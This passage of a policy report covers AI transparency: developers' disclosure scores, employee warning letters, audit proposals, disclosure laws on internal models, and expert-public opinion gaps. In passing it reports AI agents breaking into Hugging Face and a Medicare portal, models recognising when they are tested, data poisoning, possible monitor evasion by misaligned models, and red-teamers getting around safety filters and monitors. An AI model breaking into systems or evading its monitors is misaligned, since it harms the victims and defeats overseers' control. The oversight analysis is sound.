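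The pattern of disclosure fits this account fairly well. Customers care about what a model can do, and 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities. Only four evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results when it came out. Businesses that build products on a model have more reason than consumers to ask about its origins. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two consumer companies. IBM treats openness as a selling point. One of its researchers sums up the pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made" in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*.

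Four companies is a small sample, though, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. A company that declined to take part told the index team that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that serve businesses.

### Developers' reasons for secrecy

The developers mostly cite trade secrets. On 27 indicators, Anthropic answers that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argues more specifically that a figure for computing power could help competitors work out its methods if they combined it with the number of parameters and a summary of the training data.

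Google also cites security and misuse concerns. It warns that the same combination of facts could help malicious people reverse-engineer its approach and find vulnerabilities. Attackers who knew exactly which sources a developer used could plant harmful material there for the next model to learn from, which is known as data poisoning. For environmental impact, Google's reason is that the industry has no standard way to report it.

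Some of these reasons are good, but they don't justify everything that companies leave out. A precise list of data sources would help both rivals and attackers, and a developer of dangerous capabilities shouldn't publish instructions for reproducing them. But an attacker would have no obvious use for the amount of water that a training run consumed. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think that this much detail does little or no harm to security.

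IBM's score of 95 is only a partial answer to the argument about trade secrets. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, and Writer estimates $7 million to $8 million for its own. A leading model costs hundreds of millions, so a competitor would gain much more from OpenAI's methods than from IBM's. IBM and Writer show that a developer can publish nearly everything and stay in business, but not that a frontier developer could do so without losing much to competitors. Still, developers sometimes change their minds about what has to stay secret, as OpenAI did with its loss figures.

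Companies do not usually cite legal risk when they explain why they withhold information about their data, though Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. The stated motives should be read with caution, because an outsider cannot tell whether "proprietary" refers to a clever method of filtering text or a collection of books that the company had no right to copy.

### What the scores do not measure

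The scores don't measure how much a company knows and withholds, so two companies that each score 40 may be withholding very different things. The index also concentrates on one public model per company. Its indicators cover a roadmap of future models, but not test results from models that only staff can use. Anthropic scored highest of the large developers, but none of its 46 points are for disclosing how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones.

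Because every indicator counts equally, a company gets as much credit for publishing its organisation chart as for publishing an evaluation of its model's risks. For readers who care about one subject, the score for that subject is more useful than the total.

A point for publishing a test also doesn't mean that the test was sound. The team relies on what companies publish about themselves and does not rerun their evaluations. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model scored well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers.

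## Employee warnings, outside auditors and disclosure laws

Information that a developer does not publish can still get out through employees who speak up, outsiders to whom the company gives access, or laws that require disclosure. Employees have attracted the most attention, mainly through two open letters and some very public resignations.

### The Right to Warn letter and OpenAI's exit agreements

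On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of whom had worked at OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious different risks are. They added that companies had little duty to tell governments about any of this, and no duty at all to tell civil society.

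"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, says that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public about their concerns. Whistleblower law was little help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet regulated. It may not protect an engineer who reports that a company is about to release a model the engineer believes is dangerous, because the release may be legal.

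The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that staff have already earned;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff discuss their concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

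The last request goes furthest, but the signatories accepted that where an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it before going public.

The request about criticism and money came from recent experience. In May 2024, Vox reported on the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2024), it banned them for life from criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars.

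OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never used the provision and that he hadn't known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. A few days later, Vox obtained documents that appeared to conflict with this. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing threats to cancel equity, though a signature doesn't prove that he had noticed the clause. On 23 May, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban and promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI's never having enforced the clause is only a partial defence, since a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

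OpenAI made this concession 12 days before the letter appeared, but a former employee who is free to call the company reckless may still be unable to reveal the test result that led to that opinion. This may be why the letter contains no new facts about any particular model. That week, the technology newsletter Platformer ran a story headlined *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in which signatory Daniel Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of recklessly racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do anything a human can. Another signatory, William Saunders, told a Senate committee in September that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He called for mandatory transparency and an independent oversight organisation (Saunders, 2024).

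### Pacing the Frontier

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had nearly a hundred times as many signatories as the first, including some of the people the first had criticised. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed.

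The signatories worried about AI systems that design their own successors. They argued that AI capabilities might develop faster than anyone could understand or control, and that society might then need more time. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces most of the letter's text.

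In *Pacing the Frontier*, a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list of signatories late on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, of which 47% were from Anthropic, 29% from OpenAI, 17% from Google and 5% from Meta. About a quarter were anonymous. In 2024, four of the five signatories who still worked at an AI company had withheld their names. Speaking out had presumably become safer, but the later letter was also much easier to sign, because it contained no accusations against employers and several employers' leaders had signed it.

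The letter, signed by more than a thousand insiders, is good evidence that worry about self-improving AI is common among staff. Outsiders can learn little from it about why the signatories are worried, and nothing about what they have seen. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a nonprofit, told Nolan he guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with several causes.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

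Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories from Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post with more than 100 million views, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

Jacob Coxon had more to lose than most people who leave. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, but those gave him a reason to praise the company rather than attack it. That he gave up his Anthropic shares is a good reason to think he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his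 warning was correct.

Coxon's statements deserve different amounts of trust. He said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. He was well placed to observe this, and Anthropic's chief scientist has also acknowledged it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave some support to Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Such an admission from a current employee is arguably more informative than Coxon's resignation.

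Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about the future, and told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The date he gave for a possible catastrophe is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and even insiders cannot reliably predict what their next model will do.

### Why a thousand signatures are not a thousand pieces of evidence

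Employees who sign the same letter should not be counted as separate witnesses, since they work together and read much of the same material. If their signatures were independent, and each person were just 1% more likely to sign if the danger is real than if it isn't, 1,134 signatures would multiply the odds by 1.01^1134, or almost 80,000. A reader who started at even odds would end up practically certain, even though each signature is almost no evidence by itself.

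The signatories also chose to sign and chose where to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have long emphasised safety, so the company probably attracts people who were already worried about AI. The list includes a recruiter, a content producer and sales staff, who may know little more about unreleased models than a well-read outsider. But people who think AI development is unacceptably dangerous may refuse to work at these companies, so staff could underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it.

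Financial interests could also bias employees' testimony in either direction. A warning that AI will soon be enormously powerful might raise the company's share price. But rules that slowed AI development would probably reduce its revenue, unless they mainly held back smaller competitors.

Testimony is most useful when it contains something others can check. By that standard, the letters and resignations are better reasons to investigate the companies than substitutes for doing so.

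### What an auditor would need to see

Auditors can look for problems that employees may not come across and so cannot report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because some details should stay confidential and others take an expert to interpret.

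They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The dates are their estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit can achieve | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Finds glaring problems but relies heavily on what the company says | Already |
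| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Finds negligence and cherry-picked test results | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; relevant internal messages; any system or decision the auditor chooses | Finds subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Possibly early 2027 |
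| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Rules out serious deception | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The difference matters a lot for unreleased models. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That could be true of the audited system even if the company's staff were using a much more dangerous one that the auditor had never heard of.

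The proposal is therefore to audit whole companies rather than single models. Suppose a developer has excellent filters on the service its customers use but stores its model weights carelessly. An audit of the service would make the company look safe, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

There is already some evidence that access helps developers as well as informing outsiders. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers worked with non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters and found ways around them, and the companies used what they found to improve the filters.

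### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedding could solve a problem with short audits, whose conclusions can be out of date within days or weeks because systems change constantly. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

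The best-documented inspection since then is METR's investigation of research speed at Anthropic, though it began in August, before the pledge. It resembled AAL-2 in length and in access to staff and internal data, but it focused on one question, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

An audit can still work with redactions if someone who can act on the findings, and who does not answer to the company's management, sees everything. Brundage and colleagues expect the public to get a shortened version, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator get the full one. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain from more auditing. They also know better than most people what companies currently refuse to show.

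### What the laws require

A company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily, and voluntary transparency has had the same problem. Transformer's 2025 opinion piece *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that Google had promised the White House it would publish reports on significant new models, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety test results. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

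California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, turn some of these promises into legal duties for large frontier developers. The EU has the AI Act and a code of practice that explains how companies can comply with it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these rules as they stood in January 2026, so the paper does not cover a third state law, Illinois's SB 315.

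| What the developer must report | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its general plan for managing serious risks | To the public; updates within 30 days of a material change | Same as California | To regulators, as a high-level description |
| Facts about a particular model | To the public, before making a new model available to others | Same as California | To regulators, in detail, when it puts the model on the market |
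| Risks from its own use of models | To the state, in a confidential summary every quarter | Same as California | To regulators, as part of the report on the model |
| Serious incidents | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | To the state within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same emergencies | To regulators, at any stage of the model's life |

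According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its 72-hour deadline did not apply to the intrusions of 2026.

OpenAI told the Australian government about its break-in at the Medicare portal 29 days after recording it. If these rules had covered the case and the deadlines had run from that record, California's would have required a report 14 days earlier and New York's 26 days earlier. Neither would have helped OpenAI find the break-in sooner. The report would have gone to an American state office rather than the victim, although officials may pass reports on to other public bodies.

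California's law also protects whistleblowers. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. This is part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted, but they also wanted the channel to reach regulators and an independent organisation. The protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon researched pre-training, so he might well not have qualified. New York's law has no equivalent provisions.

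That limitation matters because, according to Kwon and Casper, insiders may be the only reliable source of information about some violations. A researcher who builds a model can discover a dangerous ability before the safety team does, so the law should probably protect both researchers and safety staff.

### Why internal models mostly escape

All these rules touch on internal deployment, but Kwon and Casper find that they cover it poorly. The main reason is that lawmakers borrowed ideas from product safety, where a company develops a product, finishes it and sells it. The sale gives regulators an obvious moment to check the product, and customers complain if it goes wrong. A model that only staff use may never have such a moment, and it has no customers to complain.

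It is often unclear when the duties begin. In California and New York, developers must review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or to use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company depends on it. A developer could use a model to write much of its code and still call this research.

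The EU's rules on internal models are less clear. The AI Act covers systems that companies put into service for their own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial AI development shouldn't count as scientific research. They also note that, under the Act, a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If so, the detailed model report would seem to be due for many internal models as well. But Kwon and Casper also assume that European regulators will usually get only the high-level plan for these models, so they leave the question unsettled.

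Internal models also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it on its own code and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more. The company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it can call each one minor. A quarterly summary limits the delay to about three months, but the public learned of Anthropic's recent internal models at least that quickly from the company, the press and METR.

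Regulators also have little ability to check what companies tell them. The quarterly reports are summaries without the underlying test data, and neither California nor New York can independently verify them. New York requires large developers to register, so officials there know which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have. California has no register. A federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first need to know whom to ask, which requires the kind of information the bill is supposed to help them get.

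This is partly a choice. Nuclear regulators have on-site inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, so an industry can keep secrets and still be closely supervised. The lawmakers who led work on three state AI laws do not appear to think disclosure is enough either. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on developers to slow down together and wrote that such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

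### What developers could report about internal models

The laws let companies decide much of what goes into a report on internal use. Charnock and colleagues suggest requesting more specific information, including what share of a company's internal computing goes to internal models and whether those models are much better than the public ones in areas such as hacking. The company would also disclose how long the models usually work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors.

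Answers to these questions would have been useful in 2026. An outsider who knew how long OpenAI's agents ran unsupervised, and how well the monitoring had performed in tests, could have seen the risk before the agents reached Hugging Face. A score on a coding benchmark would have helped much less.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single report format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. Whenever a developer started to use a substantially more capable or riskier model, it would write a new report arguing that this use was safe. Tying reports to new models makes more sense than relying only on the calendar. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement, somewhat longer than the month that Buck and Anders gave. If reports were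 only quarterly, that whole period could fall between two deadlines.

Kwon and Casper consider going further by basing the duties on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would stop a company from avoiding the rules by calling everything research, but regulators would have trouble checking how the model is used. A threshold based on the computing power a model uses would be easier to verify but might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

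### Cost, leaks and box-ticking

Developers can reasonably object that this takes time and money. Complex tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies already run similar tests before a release, and suggest testing internal models every 90 days or at each major update, whichever comes sooner. That seems affordable for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Full audits are more expensive, and if only careful companies pay for them, careless ones gain an advantage, which is an argument for making audits compulsory, at least for the largest developers.

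Leaks are a more serious worry. If rivals learned that a company had shifted much of its computing to internal research, they could infer its strategy and do the same, which would speed up the race. Details of the monitoring system might help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues would publish only general summaries, sometimes after a delay, and give the details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. Banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already share secrets with regulators in similar ways. But each additional recipient could leak the information, and the public has to trust people it can't check. A regulator may also dislike what it reads, even in a summary, but exposing the company to that scrutiny is one of the main reasons to have the report.

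Box-ticking is the hardest problem to fix. Companies can complete every form and pass every audit without becoming safer, particularly if they choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Auditors would also answer to a nonprofit, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, that could withdraw their accreditation. They would choose their own tests instead of only confirming the company's.

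Even an honest auditor's work can become a formality if the tests no longer show differences between models. Some of the benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues recommend may be close to their ceiling for the best models. If so, a company could report its scores every quarter and reveal almost nothing about how much its models had improved. The lists of required tests would therefore need frequent revision, and the developer's own staff often know best when a test has stopped working.

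## What the public believes, what experts believe and which models people use

Most people will never read a system card, and their beliefs about AI come from the news, other people and whichever AI products they have tried. In surveys, these beliefs differ sharply from those of AI experts, especially about the future. Some of the difference exists because experts know things the public doesn't, but less of it than one might assume from the headline numbers.

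### Pew's survey of experts and the public

In 2024, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked the American public and AI experts many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 American adults, surveyed from 12 to 18 August, and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed from 14 August to 31 October.

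The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population. No list of AI experts exists, so Pew collected the names of authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which ranged from research meetings to trade shows and events on ethics and policy. About 12% of these people completed the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, 40% were students and 74% were men. Only 21%, or about 210 people, worked for private companies, and Pew did not report how many of those worked for frontier developers. The survey therefore reflects the views of AI researchers better than those of developers' staff.

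The table gives some of the largest and smallest differences. The predictions are about the United States over the next 20 years.

| Opinion | Experts | Public | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% | 57 |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
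| AI will be good for the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| AI will be good for the country overall | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | −25 |
| AI will be good for elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |
| I worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% | −2 |
| I am extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |

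Differences of 50 points are rare even on subjects where scientists and the public famously disagree. When Pew compared the two in 2014, 88% of American scientists and 37% of adults thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, a 51-point difference. The groups differed by 37 points on whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, but by only 4 on whether the International Space Station had been a good investment.

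The gap between experts and the public on AI is about as large as the one on genetically modified food, but it is weaker evidence that the public is missing something. Scientists had studied the safety of those foods for decades, whereas nobody can yet observe how AI will have affected jobs by 2044, so the experts' answers must rest partly on guesswork and temperament.

### Separating facts from hopes

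The two groups could both be right about their own prospects, so the 52-point difference on personal benefit doesn't have to reflect a disagreement about AI. People who research AI for a living will probably do well if its use grows. A cashier has less reason to expect that, and 73% of each group think AI will reduce the number of cashiers.

Predictions about the economy or medicine are harder to classify, because they depend on knowledge of the technology as well as on hope and trust. But disagreement among the experts suggests that much of the gap has little to do with knowledge. Among experts, 63% of men but 36% of women think AI will be good for the country. That is a difference of 27 points, compared with 39 between all experts and the public. If half of the experts had been women, about 50% of experts would have been optimistic rather than 56%, and the gap with the public would have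 been 33 points.

Experts' views also vary by employer. Among those at universities, 60% have little or no confidence that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company experts may know more about the safeguards, or they may think better of the kind of organisation that employs them.

Opinion also varies a lot between countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 81% of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, but only 31% of Americans trust theirs. The two groups are judging different governments, and a difference in knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

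In the same report, American experts and the public have almost identical expectations of how AI will affect cashiers and journalists, and similar shares of each group want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The report therefore exaggerates when it claims that the two groups disagree on nearly everything about AI's future except its harm to elections and personal relationships.

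Pew's most factual questions were about whether AI could already do eight tasks better or worse than people who do them for a living. On average, experts were 16 percentage points more likely than the public to say AI would do better. They were 26 points more likely to give the positive answer to ten questions about AI's effects over the next 20 years. The gap is clearly smaller for questions about the present, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of questions cover different subjects.

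| Task | AI does better: experts / public | AI does worse: experts / public | Not sure: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving someone somewhere | 51% / 19% | 26% / 37% | 5% / 23% |
| Customer service | 42% / 19% | 38% / 47% | 4% / 16% |
| Medical diagnosis | 41% / 26% | 31% / 33% | 9% / 26% |
| Writing a news story | 33% / 19% | 47% / 41% | 4% / 20% |
| Writing a song | 16% / 14% | 62% / 43% | 6% / 23% |

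On medical diagnosis, almost the same share of each group thinks AI does worse than doctors. Much of the difference between the groups comes from members of the public who say they don't know, which is a reasonable answer for someone who has never seen the evidence. Experts have firmer opinions than the public, but not always more favorable ones. They are more likely to say that AI is worse than people at writing songs and news stories.

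Driving is probably the survey's best example of a knowledge gap. Experts are much more impressed with self-driving cars than the public is, and 62% of them expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Here, knowing more about AI seems to make people more pessimistic about jobs.

Experts and the public also differ on how often people encounter AI. Pew found that about 79% of experts think Americans interact with it at least several times a day, but only 27% of adults say they do. Stanford HAI notes that people may not count AI inside other products, such as navigation and recommendation systems. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Pew asked experts about other people and the public about themselves. Still, many people probably use AI without realising it, and companies could make them aware of it by labelling their products.

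### Forecasts that can be checked

Forecasts are a better test of who is well informed, because they eventually prove right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

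In one question, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's tests by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and while it was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and within 25 minutes of the other two.

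The record can't fall unless METR revises its results, so the experts' median will end up closer than the public's if any model gets past 3 hours 12 minutes by the end of the year. That is very likely, since METR has since reported further gains on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But it doesn't make the experts much better informed. If the record doubled every seven months from 8 May, it would reach 6.7 hours by the end of December, almost twice the experts' forecast and a little over twice the public's. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 12 hours, and the difference between 3 and 3.4 hours would hardly matter. (METR has also changed its set of tasks, so later figures may not be strictly comparable.)

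The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's older, slower trend. The public's forecast implies one doubling in eight months. Specialists who followed the data closely expected faster progress. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months, down from 5.5. From the same starting point, their new estimates would have implied a record of roughly 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. On this question, the main gap was therefore between a few specialists and everyone else, including most of the experts.

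Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's test results 13 days before the survey opened, so secrecy doesn't explain the low forecasts. The forecasters had access to evidence of a large jump in ability, even if few of them had worked out what it would mean for METR's measure.

The groups disagreed much more about the year when an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If progress is steady, reaching eight hours by the end of 2037 means that the time horizon doubles about once every five years, while the experts' median implies a doubling roughly every two years. Both rates are hard to reconcile with the same groups' forecasts for 2026, unless they expected progress to slow dramatically. If the record keeps doubling every seven months from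 the Mythos result, it will pass eight hours around February 2027, and the public's median will be more than ten years too late.

### Other questions with answers

Experts have also badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

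The public usually expects slower AI progress than experts do. Stanford HAI reports that the two groups agreed on 9% of the institute's forecasts about AI capabilities. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The public did, however, give AI a better chance than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. These are famous mathematical problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize for a solution. If the proof that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude's help counts as AI solving one of these problems, the public's forecast was better. That may have been luck, since one event is weak evidence of how good a probability was.

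Some published figures make the gap look larger than it is. The highlights of Stanford HAI's chapter state that experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, compared with the public's estimate of 10%. The body of the chapter puts the experts' median at 18%, which must be the correct figure because the chapter also gives the difference between the groups as 8.2 points.

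Who counts as the public also matters. In the April–May survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, close to Pew's 56%. But 42% of the public agreed, compared with only 17% in Pew's survey, so the gap was less than 16 points rather than 39. Opinions may have changed between the two surveys, which may also have offered different answer options. The institute's public panel, however, consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights them to resemble the population, but weighting for age or education can't make unusually engaged people representative. The wider public's forecasts of AI progress might therefore be further from the experts' than these surveys suggest.

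Superforecasters, who need not work in AI, were the most optimistic of the three groups, at 69.8%. This counts against the idea that experts are optimistic only because they earn a living from the technology. The optimists could still be wrong, since good forecasters can share a mistake.

Experts and superforecasters also seem to revise their beliefs faster than the public. The institute twice asked people to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts who answered both times, but by 0.07 among the public.

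Following AI closely may affect people's forecasts of its progress more than working on it does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy professionals. An economist who follows AI thus seems to predict about as much progress as someone who works in the industry. The leaders of frontier AI companies, however, expect much faster progress than the median expert. Their forecasts may reflect access to models that others haven't seen, their commercial interests or both.

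### Karpathy's explanation

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, argued that people disagree about AI's abilities partly because they use different products for different purposes. Many people still judge AI by a free version of ChatGPT they tried some time ago, or have watched videos of its voice mode getting simple questions wrong. Professional programmers who pay for the best agents see them finish jobs that would take a person days. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI and programming, quotes Karpathy's main example, in which OpenAI's free voice mode fails at the silliest questions while the best paid version of Codex, its programming agent, can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base or finding security flaws.

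Willison suspects that many people don't know how old the voice model is. Willison places it in the generation of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Voice mode also gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, though models can be wrong about themselves. The model's age is easy to miss because it feels natural to assume that the AI you can talk to is the cleverest one.

Someone who judged AI by voice mode in April 2026 was therefore about two years behind, while Anthropic's staff had a model of the Mythos class only about three months before the public could use one. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 11-fold in two years, and if they double every four months, they grow 64-fold. These figures apply only to software tasks like METR's, and some people who use voice mode also use better models. Still, a casual user may be much further behind the best public model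 than that model is behind the unreleased ones, and closing the first gap doesn't require any developer to disclose a secret.

Karpathy's explanation also depends on the kind of work people do. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a computer can recognise a good answer, as it can by running a program's tests. There is no equivalent test for a letter of condolence or advice about a difficult boss, so models have improved less at those. Karpathy adds that businesses will pay a lot for help with programming, so AI developers concentrate on it.

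Researchers who follow AI coding closely have had similar experiences. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), a researcher reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations. He then raised his expectations, and Opus 4.6 still beat them. But the claim in the title covers only tasks that are easy to verify, which excludes the evaluation-design task on which models did badly in METR's tests.

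An experiment could test which of Karpathy's two explanations matters more by giving a random group of ordinary users a free month with the best model and comparing their views with those of a similar group without it. If people underestimate AI mainly because they use old models, many of those given access should change their minds. If the main reason is that progress has been concentrated in programming and mathematics, most would notice only a modest improvement in their recipes and emails, and would go back to their previous opinion.

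### How many people use the strongest models

In Pew's 2024 survey, 98% of experts and a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. That 65-point difference is larger than any in the table of opinions above. Among people who had used one, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Another 21% of users among the public found them not too helpful or not at all helpful.

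Use has grown since then, although more slowly than the technology has improved. The share of Americans who say they interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% in August 2024 to 31% in 2025. Stanford HAI also cites a survey of 47 countries in which 58% of employees said they used AI at work regularly or fairly regularly. That survey was online and probably overstates use in some poorer countries, where respondents were more urban and educated than average.

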